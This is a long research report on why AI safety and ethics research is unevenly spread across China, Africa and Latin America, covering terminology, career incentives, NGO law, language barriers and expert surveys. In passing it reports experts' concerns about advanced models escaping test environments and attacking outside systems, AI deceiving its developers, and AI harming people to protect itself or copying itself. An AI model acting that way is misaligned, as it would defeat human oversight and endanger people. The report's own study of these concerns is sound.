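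Nearly all these figures come from Concordia AI, which works in the field it measures and has reason to show foreign partners that Chinese researchers take safety seriously. Its 2024 report came with a public database, so outsiders can check which papers it included.

### What anquan means

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". The usual term for AI safety, *rengong zhineng anquan*, can therefore refer to keeping a powerful model under human control, protecting a model from hackers, or stopping a chatbot from discussing forbidden political subjects. Translators often write "safety/security" when they can't tell which the author meant.

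This can make counts too high or too low. A paper on "*anquan* evaluation of large models" might test whether models help people make nerve agents, whether hackers can extract users' data, or whether the models criticise the Party. A search for the Chinese term would find all three. But if the word is translated as "security" in the nerve agent paper, an English search for "AI safety" would miss the one paper that a safety organisation would most want to read.

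*The State of AI Safety in China* defines AI safety by subject. It includes the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological and chemical weapons, as well as attacks designed to make a model misbehave. It excludes model theft, data security, the physical protection of computing facilities, and autonomous weapons. Some work is still hard to classify, such as a safety benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory that tests for both ordinary harmful answers and Chinese values such as harmony.

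The ambiguity is greater in government documents. China's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, from 2021 and 2022, required "safety/security evaluations", mainly to control politically sensitive content and protect citizens' rights. Human Rights in China (HRIC), an advocacy group, cites research showing that technical standards for generative AI treat departures from the Party's account of events as a security risk. HRIC also reports in *digital rights report july 2026* (2026) that the Chinese model Kimi K3 avoided answering when HRIC asked it what happened in China on 4 June 1989. A Chinese company can pass many *anquan* (safety/security) tests without anyone checking whether its model would help with a biological weapon, because no law requires that check.

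Context sometimes shows which meaning of *anquan* is intended. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for oversight to ensure the *anquan* of AI. Sheehan noted that the clause came in a passage on disasters, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content appeared in a separate section. He concluded that it referred to large-scale threats to the public, not censorship. An official explainer made this reading less certain by mentioning jobs, privacy and international relations, but a later article in the Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, called for research on the safety and controllability of large general-purpose models.

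CAICT's report on the subject covers a similarly wide area. The test results that ChinAI found in the report's first half were about hallucination, which means stating false things as fact. All fifteen models hallucinated more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. A Western safety organisation would probably call this a reliability problem.

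### Ethics through committees

China handles AI ethics mainly through expert committees, reviews inside institutions and regulation. It does not seem to have a well-known equivalent of the independent groups in Europe and the United States, such as AlgorithmWatch and the AI Now Institute, that investigate AI systems and campaign for stricter rules.

An expert committee of China's Ministry of Science and Technology published six ethical norms for AI in 2021. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, chaired the committee, and Zeng Yi is also a member. One norm was that AI should always remain under human control, which most Western researchers would classify as a safety issue. The norms were not binding and came from only one ministry.

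Trial rules from the ministry and nine other government departments, in force since December 2023, require universities, institutes and companies to set up an ethics review committee if their AI research raises sensitive ethical questions. The committees include specialists in ethics and law as well as scientists, and some members must come from outside the institution. Certain projects, including those developing algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, also need a second review by outside experts. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers regulations specifically on AI ethics review that the authorities produced in 2026.

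These committees resemble the boards that review medical research. They can ask a laboratory to change a project before it starts. But they answer to the institutions that appoint them and to the ministries that wrote the rules, so they are unlikely to publish an investigation into how the police use facial recognition.

Chinese regulators act on many of the problems that ethics researchers study. Rules on AI companions, for instance, ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14. Three groups of legal scholars have also drafted model AI laws, the latest at Nanjing University. Regulators and scholars can do this work without publishing at the FAccT conference, where Chinese institutions are nearly absent.

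### Career rewards

One explanation for the limited ties between Chinese researchers and foreign safety networks is that Chinese universities reward publications in ranked journals and conferences, but not LessWrong posts or reports for nonprofits. A young researcher at Fudan University therefore has good reason to submit a finished project to ICML, even if more people at Redwood Research would read it as a forum post.

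There is good evidence that ranked publications matter to scientists' careers in China. The Economist found that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. During the NeurIPS sanctions dispute, the China Association for Science and Technology restricted its recognition of papers from the conference, which would have been pointless if recognition did little for a career. The leaders of AI safety research in China have done well under this ordinary system of rewards. Eight of Concordia AI's eleven groups had a senior safety researcher with a best-paper award or nomination, or a place among the most-cited 2% in their subject.

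Nobody seems to have asked Chinese safety researchers whether these rewards keep them out of foreign networks. According to Cognitive Revolution, work presented at one event in China credited Apollo Research, METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute as inspiration, and a large Chinese technology company was using an AI agent to summarise American safety discussions every day. Chinese researchers evidently follow the network even when they don't contribute to it. Career rewards could explain this, since reading a forum takes much less time than writing for it, but a language barrier could too.

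The explanation can't account for China's relatively low share of safety papers, because the main conferences accept more safety papers every year and those papers count towards promotion like any others. Chinese groups also post preprints before conferences accept them, so they can reach foreign readers quickly.

American professors also need papers in top venues. The bigger difference may be that a researcher in Berkeley who prefers writing forum posts can leave the university for an organisation that values that work. Beijing has very few such organisations, so career rewards probably matter most in combination with the shortage of independent employers.

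Joint work with foreigners provides mixed evidence. Yao and Xue wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in *Science*, a prestigious journal where publication brings plenty of academic credit. They have also signed joint statements, which bring hardly any, including some from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. But both are senior scholars who no longer depend on promotion, so their signatures don't show that a junior researcher could spend time on such work without hurting their chances of promotion.

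### Legal limits on independent groups

Another explanation is that Chinese law makes independent safety organisations hard to fund. The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The Overseas NGO Law of the same year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and puts them under the oversight of the public security authorities.

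A Californian funder can't support a group in Beijing as easily as one in London. According to research by Shawn Shieh that ChinaTalk cites, many Chinese nonprofits received 80–90% of their funding from abroad before the Overseas NGO Law, and 80–90% from Chinese sources in the years after it. These are shares, so they don't show how much foreign funding fell or how much Chinese giving grew.

Chinese donors have not filled the gap in AI safety funding, and a lack of money is only part of the reason. Charities in China received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Around 10% of Chinese donations, or roughly $2 billion, went to scientific research. That is several times the $250–600 million that ChinaTalk estimates Western philanthropists spend on AI safety each year, so a small part of China's existing research donations could pay for a sizeable field.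 ChinaTalk argues that donors stick to causes the government already recognises, such as health and education. Companies also supply 77% of donations in China, and they may be less willing than wealthy individuals to back an unfamiliar cause.

The result is a shortage of jobs. A ChinaTalk writer met many people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time, but found that graduates had few options beyond underfunded doctoral places and a handful of posts. This is one person's experience, though it is consistent with the small number of organisations. It also suggests why state laboratories can't fully replace independent ones. A young researcher at a small American nonprofit can spend years on an idea that neither the government nor a large company cares about, while one at a state laboratory usually needs senior people to approve the project first.

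Political limits don't seem to prevent discussion of severe AI risks. In July 2026, Bengio spoke at Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai alongside Zhou and Xue. In September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, warned about advanced models escaping their test environments and attacking outside systems. These people may be able to speak openly partly because they work within state-approved institutions. An independent campaign against a government AI project would test the political limits much more.

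Chinese academics also have less need for campaign groups than American ones do. They often sit on committees that advise the government, and Sheehan thinks they have more influence on AI policy than academics in the United States, where company executives often dominate the debate. CnAISDA grew out of lobbying by well-connected scholars. Professors who can brief a ministry may see little point in starting a nonprofit, even if the law made it easy.

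The laws also apply to organisations and their funding. They don't forbid a doctoral student in Shanghai from posting on a forum, writing a paper with someone at Berkeley or applying to MATS. Legal limits therefore explain China's lack of independent safety organisations better than they explain the scarcity of Chinese people in foreign ones.

Yao, Xue, Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, another computer scientist, account for much of the best-known contact with foreign researchers through joint statements and papers. But Chinese groups now produce 50–60 safety papers a month, and most of the authors are presumably younger and less well known. Some may also have collaborators abroad. Anyone could use Concordia AI's database to count how many of its papers have co-authors at foreign institutions, but nobody seems to have published that figure.

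## Machine learning communities in Africa and Latin America and what they work on

Africa and Latin America together had only 11 first authors in The Economist's chart of NeurIPS 2025. Brazil, Chile and Colombia had three each, and South Africa and Kenya had one each.

These numbers are too small to give stable representation ratios by country, and the chart also misses many researchers. It counts Africans and Latin Americans abroad under the countries where they work. Much African research is also about language, and specialists often present that work at language-processing conferences instead of NeurIPS. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of two decades of computing research on African languages, covers about 2,200 papers by 4,900 authors. Not all of them work in Africa, since the survey's own team includes people at universities in Mexico, Germany and Britain as well as Nigeria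 and Ethiopia.

### How the African networks began

The largest African network is the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual week of teaching, research talks and mentoring. *Indaba* is the isiZulu word for an important community meeting. It was first held in 2017 at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Vukosi Marivate, a co-founder and now a professor at the University of Pretoria, writes in *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its people* (2026) that the aim is for Africans to shape AI and not just consume it. The meeting moves every year, and was in Senegal in 2024, Rwanda in 2025 and Nigeria in August 2026. It returns to South Africa in 2027.

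Deep Learning Indaba's meeting in Rwanda had 2,974 applicants and 988 in-person attendees, according to its *Urunana Impact Report* (2026). About 600 people had attended in Senegal the year before. The organisers gave 390 travel grants, nearly twice as many as in 2024. They also support national meetings called IndabaX, 44 of which took place in 2025. These drew about 6,000 people in total and received an average grant of $2,000 each.

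Few attendees are established researchers. The organisers counted 120 academics in Rwanda, and their percentages suggest that about 73 were teaching staff, 27 research fellows and 19 junior faculty. That leaves many students for each person who could supervise a research project. The Indaba's mentoring programme, which matched 135 pairs in 2025, is meant to make up for some of this. The organisers admit that they have not yet systematically measured whether any of it changes careers, and have only now started to survey former participants.

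The Indaba also published its first full proceedings in 2025. Reviewers accepted 19 of about 95 submissions, and the accepted papers appeared in the same series as ICML's. Counts that cover only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR exclude these papers.

Money comes from 38 main donors, the largest of which supplies less than 15% of the budget. They include the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust, Google, Apple, Microsoft, the British and Canadian governments' development programmes, African companies, and Rwanda's ministry for technology. The list also includes the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on AI ethics, but not Coefficient Giving, the main philanthropic funder of AI safety.

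South Africans Laura Martinus and Jade Abbott launched Masakhane at the 2019 Indaba as an open online effort, according to *Masakhane* (2020). The name means "we build together" in isiZulu. According to Slator's *The Masakhane Project Puts Africa on the Machine Translation Map*, the founders saw a cycle in which speakers of African languages expected that nobody would accept their languages for serious communication, so translation projects got little funding, and the lack of translated text then made the languages harder to use.

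By February 2020 Masakhane had 144 participants from 17 African countries, the United States and Germany, as *Lanfrica* (2020) reports. It later grew to more than 1,000 researchers, according to Ars Electronica's *Masakhane*, a prize entry. The entry lists Germany's development agency and Google as supporters. Google contributed computing time.

Masakhane now also gives grants. In 2026, its African Languages Hub ran a grant round called LINGUA Africa with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm. It received more than 800 applications from 64 countries, with 85% of the applications coming from Africa, and 26 projects won grants of up to $250,000, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). About 3% of applications succeeded, and although many of the rejected projects may have been weak, far more people seem to want to do this research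 than the money can support.

Two other programmes concentrate on teaching. Data Science Africa grew out of a 2015 summer school in Nyeri, Kenya. The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS) launched a master's degree in machine intelligence in Rwanda in 2018, with money from Google and Facebook. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), Masakhane's main early paper, lists the degree programme among its author affiliations.

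### Latin America's meetings and national centres

KHIPU is Latin America's closest equivalent to the Indaba. It began in 2019 and meets every two years. Sponsors cover the cost, and entry is free for everyone the organisers select. Google was a leading sponsor in 2025, according to Google Research's *Google at KHIPU 2025*. The Chilean branch of Inria, France's national computing institute, has been a partner since the start.

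| | Deep Learning Indaba | KHIPU |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting | 2017 | 2019 |
| Latest meeting with figures | Kigali, 2025 | Santiago, 2025 |
| Applicants | 2,974 | more than 1,000 |
| Attending in person | 988 | more than 500 |
| Travel grants | 390 in 2025 | more than 520 over three meetings |
| Local events | 44 in 2025 | more than 30 so far |
| Next meeting | South Africa, 2027 | São Paulo, April 2027 |

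The right-hand column uses KHIPU's own figures. These are typical values for its meetings, and they are hard to reconcile. Four meetings with more than 500 people each would total more than 2,000, but KHIPU says it has trained about 1,200. The early meetings may have been smaller, or many people may have come more than once. Inria Chile's *The role of Inria and academia-industry collaboration in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports more than 800 attendees in Santiago. That could include people who came only for the parallel sessions, which were open to the wider AI community, according to KHIPU's *Parallel Sessions 2025*.

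Mexico has hosted a separate meeting, RIIAA, on AI and its applications. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, leads the region's best-known language-model project, LatamGPT, which draws on texts from institutions in many Latin American countries. Commercial chatbots already write fluent Spanish and Portuguese, so LatamGPT's backers are mainly concerned with the chatbots' limited coverage of the region. Masakhane addresses a different problem, because developers still lack enough text or speech in most African languages to build a usable model.

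### From scattered texts to translation benchmarks

Masakhane's first large project shows how researchers can start with little data. A translation model learns from pairs of sentences, such as an English sentence and its Yoruba translation. Researchers can download millions of pairs for a large European language, but for most African languages, someone has to find the texts, match the sentences, train a model and judge its translations.

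The project's organisers began by listing everyone this process needs, from writers and translators to the people who clean the data and build and evaluate the models. They then looked for people on this list who never spoke to one another. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) describes two such gaps. The people who assembled the datasets had no contact with the writers, so many of the sentence pairs were poor matches. Evaluators chose unsuitable measures of quality because they had no contact with the people who would use the translations.

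Masakhane's participants worked together through Slack, a messaging service, and GitHub, a site for sharing code. They did not need to work in a laboratory to take part, and newcomers received mentoring in return for their work. Within about half a year, more than 25 contributors had posted over 35 sets of results for at least 29 languages. *Power to the People?* (2022) reports that the finished project had 46 benchmarks, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. Anyone who builds a new model for one of those languages can now use the benchmarks to measure whether it is better.

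The project covers an impressive number of languages, but 39 is only about 2% of the more than 2,000 spoken in Africa. A benchmark may also come with a bad translation model. Sympathetic critics point out that technologists ran the project. These technologists often spoke the languages, but other speakers might have preferred a different goal, such as a speech tool for people who can't read.

Many later projects collect speech. For WAXAL, a set of African speech recordings, organisers showed people pictures on more than 50 topics and asked them to describe what they saw in their own language. People speak more naturally this way than when reading from a script, and they switch between languages as they would at home. For a second set, with more than 565 hours of audio for building artificial voices, community members worked in pairs to write scripts of 10,000 to 20,000 words and took turns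 reading and recording. Some built their own studio boxes with the project's money, according to Google Research's *WAXAL*.

According to AI4D's *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, developers can use 500 hours of speech to adapt an existing speech recognition model until it gets roughly one word in ten wrong. Few African languages have close to that much, and research concentrates on the same few. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* cites a review of more than 800 papers from 2019 to 2024 in which the 20 most-studied languages accounted for a major share of the research.

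### Testing models in Latin American Spanish

SESGO, a Colombian project named after the Spanish word for "bias", examines whether chatbots that already work well repeat stereotypes common in Latin America. Its researchers include Melissa Robles and Catalina Bernal. Most existing tests were in English and dealt with American stereotypes.

The team collected sayings and expressions that convey prejudices about gender, race, social class or nationality, and wrote questions based on them. Some questions leave out the information needed to answer them. For example, a model might be told that a rich man and a poor man were both in a shop when something went missing, and be asked who took it. The right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that picks the poor man is relying on a stereotype. Other versions supply the missing fact, to test whether the model still gives the stereotyped answer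 when there is good evidence against it.

SESGO measured both how often the models were wrong and which way they erred. It found that methods for reducing bias in English did not carry over well to Spanish. By this report's definitions SESGO is AI ethics research, but it also matters for safety testing, because a company that tests its model only in English can't assume the results hold for users in Bogotá.

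### Health, farming, climate and computing power

Language is the most common subject in the Indaba's 2025 proceedings, but researchers also presented work on farming, public health, wildlife and the climate. The winning projects in that year's competition for new projects covered a similar mix. One team is building a phone app that recognises counterfeit medicines from their packaging. Another supports midwives who screen women for cervical cancer. A third found that models that identify animals in camera-trap photographs score well overall but miss endangered species such as pangolins, because the training data includes so few of them.

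Several specialist communities began as workshops at the Indaba, including SisonkeBiotik for health and AfriClimate AI for climate. A contest to estimate the biomass of African forests from satellite images drew 435 entries from 54 teams.

Health is a priority in Latin America too. CLIAS (2025), a centre for AI and health, trains research teams across the region to build systems responsibly and consider their effects on inequality. At KHIPU in 2025, Inria Chile presented OcéanIA, its project on AI and the ocean. Other sessions covered cybersecurity and language.

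Nearly all of this takes computing power that many researchers don't have. About 5% of African AI practitioners have access to the hardware needed for serious research, according to TechCabal's *Chukwuemeka Afigbo on why Africa's deep tech moment is now* (2026). The exact figure must depend heavily on who counts as a practitioner, but funders evidently see the problem. Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement successful applicants* lists "compute only" as one of the two kinds of support projects could win.

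Scarce hardware also affects what people choose to study. Some of the Indaba's papers are about models that use less energy or run on small devices, which would suit a clinic with a poor connection. The same scarcity rules out much of the research that safety organisations value most, such as studying how a very large model behaves during training, which requires the computers to train one. Researchers with little hardware can more easily do interpretability work on small open models or test a commercial chatbot through its public interface, as SESGO did.

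### Who owns the data

African researchers had to decide who should control language data once it became valuable. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, recalls that before the pandemic people laughed at the idea of AI in African languages because they thought the continent's real problem was internet access. By 2026 large companies were keen to help. In *Linguistic Diversity*, Chair (2026) advises people to "follow the money" and suspects that much of this interest is about reaching new customers.

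Some communities don't want anyone to digitise their language. Chair describes families in which younger people saw a dataset as a way to connect with relatives, while their elders refused because the language felt personal. She thinks researchers must respect and record a refusal, but admits she doesn't know who can give permission for a whole language. Another risk is that a government that can process a minority's language automatically can spy on its speakers more easily.

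Masakhane publishes its data and other work openly, which helps both a student in Kano and a company in California, but the company may profit most because it has far more computing power. *Power to the People?* warns of this problem. To address it, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) proposed the Esethu Framework, along with a licence intended to give communities a fair share of the benefits from their data. Such a licence can work only if someone can afford to enforce it.

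African broadcasters may be the largest untapped source of data. Abdulmumin reports in *Deep Learning Indaba 2026 reflection* that one media organisation in Kano has more than 16 terabytes of material from five years, and that Nigeria has over 800 licensed media organisations. Agreeing on who may use the material is harder than converting recordings and scanned pages into text, which is fairly routine. A panel at the 2026 Indaba discussed what a person can claim a licence on and how to get consent.

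Volunteers chose to work on African languages in 2019, when there was little money in the subject, and the large grants came later. This order suggests that the research did not follow the priorities of funders such as Google and the Gates Foundation. Funders may have more influence over what happens next, since they help decide which 26 of 800 applications succeed.

### Ethics and governance bodies

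African researchers on the ethics and governance of AI work in think tanks, universities and public research bodies. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) lists many of them among its 25 authors. Seven were at the Global Center on AI Governance, which Rachel Adams leads from South Africa, and four were at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, which has a responsible AI laboratory. Others worked for Research ICT Africa, a think tank, and for South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council. Five gave affiliations in Britain, Canada or Luxembourg.

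The paper is about AI safety, yet most of these organisations would normally count as ethics or policy bodies. Cecil Abungu, who founded the ILINA Program, and a member of the Equiano Institute also co-wrote it, and both of those organisations are newer safety groups. The safety and ethics communities in Africa are small enough that they write papers together. The division between safety and ethics that Roytburg and Miller measured may partly depend on the size of the research community, since a researcher in Accra can't easily limit herself to colleagues from one side.

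In Latin America, much of the ethics work happens alongside technical research or inside government. At KHIPU in 2023, researchers presented the Montevideo Declaration, in which more than 100 specialists asked for AI that serves the public, respects democracy and human rights, and meets the region's needs. Colombia has an official ethical framework for AI.

### The newer safety groups

Groups that describe their work as AI safety are much younger and smaller. ILINA, in Nairobi, trains Africans to research severe risks from AI and how to govern them. Counts by country can easily miss this work. McAleese's list of safety organisations had no Kenyan entry, and a count by affiliation would place Abungu in Britain because he gave the University of Cambridge as his affiliation on the 2025 paper. AI Safety South Africa is in Cape Town.

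Brazil's Condor Camp started as a search for talented university students who might work on risks to humanity's survival, and moved towards AI safety in 2023. In Argentina, the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) helps local people move into AI safety careers, and an organiser in Bogotá hopes to build something similar there.

The best figures come from a research contest that Apart Research ran in 2026, with 17 local hubs in Latin America, Africa and Asia. Teams had 48 hours to write a short report on a safety or governance problem, and they submitted 216. The table totals the results by region. If location made no difference, about 20% of each region's reports would be in the top fifth.

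| Region | Hubs | Reports | In the top fifth | In the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 7 | 45 | 14 (31%) | 4 |
| Africa | 5 | 32 | 6 (19%) | 0 |
| Asia | 5 | 52 | 10 (19%) | 1 |

The other 87 reports came from people who were not at a hub. African teams did about as well as expected by chance, and Latin American teams did better, largely because of the Bogotá hub, where six of 11 reports were in the top fifth. Any given hub would do that well by chance only about 1% of the time, but the odds that at least one of 17 hubs would are higher. Bogotá seems to have been the only hub with expert mentors available all weekend, so mentoring could explain some of the difference.

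Apart reserved three of its six main prizes for Latin America, two for Asia and the Pacific, and one for Africa. Colombian teams won all three Latin American prizes. The rankings are a better guide than the prizes to how well teams performed, because every team competed for the same places.

A weekend AI safety event in Bogotá drew 179 applicants, of whom 33 attended and 25 submitted a report. Most had never done safety research. The organiser, a political scientist with a full-time job elsewhere, had six weeks to prepare and had never been to such an event. The weekend cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee. Apart paid most of this and also provided the judges and prizes.

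The organiser concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of time to keep participants working together after the weekend, rather than a lack of talent or money. The hub had plenty of applicants and was cheap to run. This is persuasive about talent but less so about money, because a salary would solve the problem of time, and a year's salary is harder to fund than a weekend event.

Organisers in Brazil say that students from poorer families often feel they have only a few chances to succeed, and that many help pay the household's bills. This makes it harder for them to wait for funding than it would be for a graduate in California. When grants for safety projects dried up in late 2022, some organisers left and did not come back, even where money arrived months later.

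AI safety has also had a reputation problem. Around the same time, scandals in the effective altruism movement made the news, and professors in Brazil, India and Mexico reportedly told students that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. These anecdotes come from one organiser and date from before ChatGPT made the subject respectable in most places. Even so, students are more likely to heed a professor's warning where there is no local safety researcher to answer it.

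### Whether safety is an imported concern

Sceptics can point to the groups' origins. Condor Camp's early message was about future generations, a central theme of effective altruism, and its organisers found that message awkward to present in a country with urgent problems of poverty and health. Apart's contest had a foreign sponsor and foreign judges. Sceptics can also fairly ask what a student in Lusaka could do about the most capable models, since they come from American and Chinese companies.

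Government priorities seem to support the sceptics. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined speeches, official statements and national AI strategies from across Africa. They found that governments were very interested in what AI could do for their economies but comparatively uninterested in safety, which they link to the pressure to catch up with richer countries. But Iluobe and Selvan consider this lack of interest a mistake. Ministers may say little about a risk because no one has briefed them on it.

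The opposite view is that Africans and Latin Americans have their own safety concerns, which the field's founders overlooked. Segun and colleagues include election deepfakes, lost jobs and a lack of computing power among Africa's AI risks, and propose an African AI safety institute. At the Bogotá hub, a former United Nations arms investigator spoke about autonomous weapons, an obvious concern in a country with a long armed conflict. Marivate lists AI safety, governance and control over computing power among the topics at the 2026 Indaba, and says the event lets Africans decide which questions matter to them.

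Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "safety". African and Latin American researchers were working on safety long before any group used the name, if the term includes deepfakes and unemployment. But the sceptics are mostly right about how the groups started if it covers only severe harm from advanced AI. Foreign money, courses and contests introduced many of the participants to that subject.

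AI safety research came to Africa and Latin America from abroad, but it may still matter locally. Machine translation also came to Africa from abroad, yet Masakhane is not seen as a foreign project, because its members chose the languages and did the work. Local safety groups have had less control over their agenda so far. A student in Bogotá who writes a good report can apply to Apart's research programme, but there is almost nowhere in Colombia to continue the work full-time. Some of the safety groups' recruits from poorer countries have left for fellowships abroad and ended up making AI systems more capable.

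Safety tests in African languages are the most promising area for local control. Segun and colleagues want such tests to be part of an early warning system for AI risks. Anthropic and OpenAI can't easily build these tests from California, since someone has to judge whether an answer in Hausa or Amharic is dangerous. Masakhane already has people who speak the languages and know how to build benchmarks.

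## Explanations from language and from differing ideas of risk

An engineer in Bogotá with modest English can learn a lot from a machine learning paper, because equations, code and benchmark results look much the same in any language. But an essay on why an advanced AI system might deceive its developers is all prose, often several thousand words of it. Such essays circulate on LessWrong, and people develop the ideas further in conversation at places such as Constellation. AI ethics draws heavily on law and the social sciences, where an argument can depend on the exact sense of a word like "accountability". A researcher whose English is good enough for ICML could therefore still miss a lot of AI safety and AI ethics.

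Researchers outside the hubs may instead know the arguments and find other problems more important. The difference matters because translating an essay helps someone who has never come across its argument, but not someone who has read it and thinks it is wrong.

### What it costs to work in English

The most detailed figures on the burden that non-native English speakers face in research come from environmental science. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues surveyed 908 researchers of eight nationalities for *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (2023). They treated the British and Nigerian respondents as native speakers, because English is an official language in both countries, and compared these respondents with those from countries with moderate English proficiency (Spain, Bolivia and Ukraine) and low proficiency (Japan, Bangladesh and Nepal).

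| | Native speakers | Moderate proficiency | Low proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | – | 47% | 91% |
| Extra time to write a paper | – | 51% | 30% |
| Extra time to prepare a talk | – | 94% | 38% |
| Had a paper rejected because of its English | 14% | 38% | 36% |
| Often had to improve the English in revision | 3% | 43% | 43% |

The figures for reading, writing and rejection are for researchers with only one English-language paper. The writing gap disappeared later in their careers, but the reading gap remained, especially for the low-proficiency group. If this also holds in machine learning, an established professor in Tokyo might write papers as fast as a colleague in Boston but still need much longer to read a series of forum posts.

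Conversation seems to be even harder. About 30% of the early-career Japanese and Spanish researchers often or always avoided English-language conferences because of the language, and about half avoided giving talks. In the low-proficiency group, more than 65% of early-career researchers often or always struggled to explain their work confidently in English. People usually join the safety network by talking to its members, so these figures are more relevant to joining the network than to publishing papers.

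None of the respondents were Chinese, and none worked in machine learning. They also estimated their own hours, and the moderate-proficiency group reported more extra time for writing and talks than the low-proficiency group, which is odd if English was the only cause. But everyone in the survey had published at least one paper in English as first author. The survey therefore excludes anyone who gave up before that point, and may understate the difficulty.

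Colombian biologists estimated that writing a paper in English took them about 97 extra hours, according to *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers*. Yet they seemed to prefer reading and writing papers in English, and technical terms gave them no extra trouble. This fits the idea that scientific papers are the easiest kind of English for a scientist, although the biologists may just have been used to English because the main journals require it.

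These disadvantages can add up over a career. *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap* estimates that women who aren't native English speakers publish up to 60% fewer English-language papers than men who are. Some of that difference is due to gender, and the count excludes papers in other languages.

### How much language can explain

Language models have probably made it easier to write in English. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimates that, after ChatGPT's release, the share of model-generated text in papers rose by 6.6 percentage points among first authors in non-English-speaking countries and by 4.6 points among those in English-speaking ones. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that authors who adopted these tools posted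 more preprints. The increase was smaller for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, at 24–46% depending on the repository. Names are only a rough guide to first language, but both results suggest that non-native speakers gain the most.

The same tools can translate and summarise, which should make reading easier. The large Chinese technology company has an AI agent summarise American safety discussions every day, so its engineers evidently don't all need to read LessWrong. Tools can less easily replace long conversations in person, such as those over lunch in Berkeley.

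The strongest objection to the language explanation is that countries' representation doesn't match how much their researchers use English. English is an official language in India and the usual language of research there, but India's representation ratio for safety articles is only 0.4 by ETO's broad count. Germany's is 1.3, and at FAccT it is around 3. Chinese researchers are the largest group of authors at NeurIPS, where everyone publishes in English.

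Language probably makes it harder for researchers from Japan or China to join the safety network, but it is a weak explanation for low shares of safety papers. Its defenders can reply that many German researchers read English easily, and that papers are poor evidence because language should matter most when people join networks. This defence holds for Germany but not for India. It holds partly for China, whose people are scarcer in safety networks than its papers are in ETO's count.

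The language explanation would be fairly easy to test. Someone could translate a set of safety essays into Japanese and check whether readers were more likely to write about safety or apply to a training programme than similar researchers who had not read them. If most readers liked the essays but did neither, the main obstacle would have to be something other than language.

### What researchers in different regions worry about

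Researchers' priorities could keep them out of AI safety even if they all read English fluently. Many in Africa and Latin America see work on local languages and health as more urgent. Others may think that severe harm from advanced AI is unlikely, or trust companies and governments to prevent it. Surveys could settle much of this, but recent ones include few people from these regions.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's reasoning and could revise their ratings. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. They also gave unemployment and inequality more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results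 within five years, even with reasonable precautions. The study's bar for a catastrophe was fairly low and included any financial loss of more than $100 billion.

About 79% of the panel came from North America and Europe, and 8% from Asia. Latin America and Africa together made up about 2%, or roughly six people, which is far too few to show what researchers there think. Some of the experts from outside North America and Europe were already in contact with the safety network, including Ng of Concordia AI and Samuel Segun, who co-wrote the proposal for an African safety agenda.

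Some evidence about China comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which invited 182 researchers to an interview and spoke to 25 of them in August and September 2025. The interviews were about whether AI could take over AI research and then improve itself faster and faster, which is called an intelligence explosion. Participants who knew Chinese AI communities described widespread scepticism there, but this evidence is second-hand, and Field and colleagues call it speculative.

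The scepticism may depend more on researchers' employers than on their nationality. In the same interviews, academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the leading American AI companies did. Most Chinese safety researchers work at universities or state laboratories, so they might be sceptical for the same reasons as American academics.

Public opinion surveys also show regional differences. Stanford HAI reports that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. An optimistic public might produce fewer students who want to work on AI's dangers, but researchers often disagree with the public about their own subject.

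### American and Chinese expert statements

Some senior Chinese experts have discussed extreme risks in much the same terms as American experts. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compiled public statements from both countries. For China, they started with the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence and added words such as "existential risk" and "alignment".

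Computer scientists at Peking University wrote in a paper that catastrophe would be the default result of an intelligence explosion. The director of a network security laboratory at Guangzhou University warned in 2020 that AI systems might harm people to protect themselves. The Chinese standards committee TC260 told companies to be careful with models that can copy themselves. Unlike the American experts, it also treated politically forbidden content as a danger.

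Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such views are. They describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority, which is compatible with the scepticism in the 2025 interviews. It also means that lack of exposure can't explain the views of China's leading experts, regardless of what a typical doctoral student has read.

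### The survey of 524 conference authors

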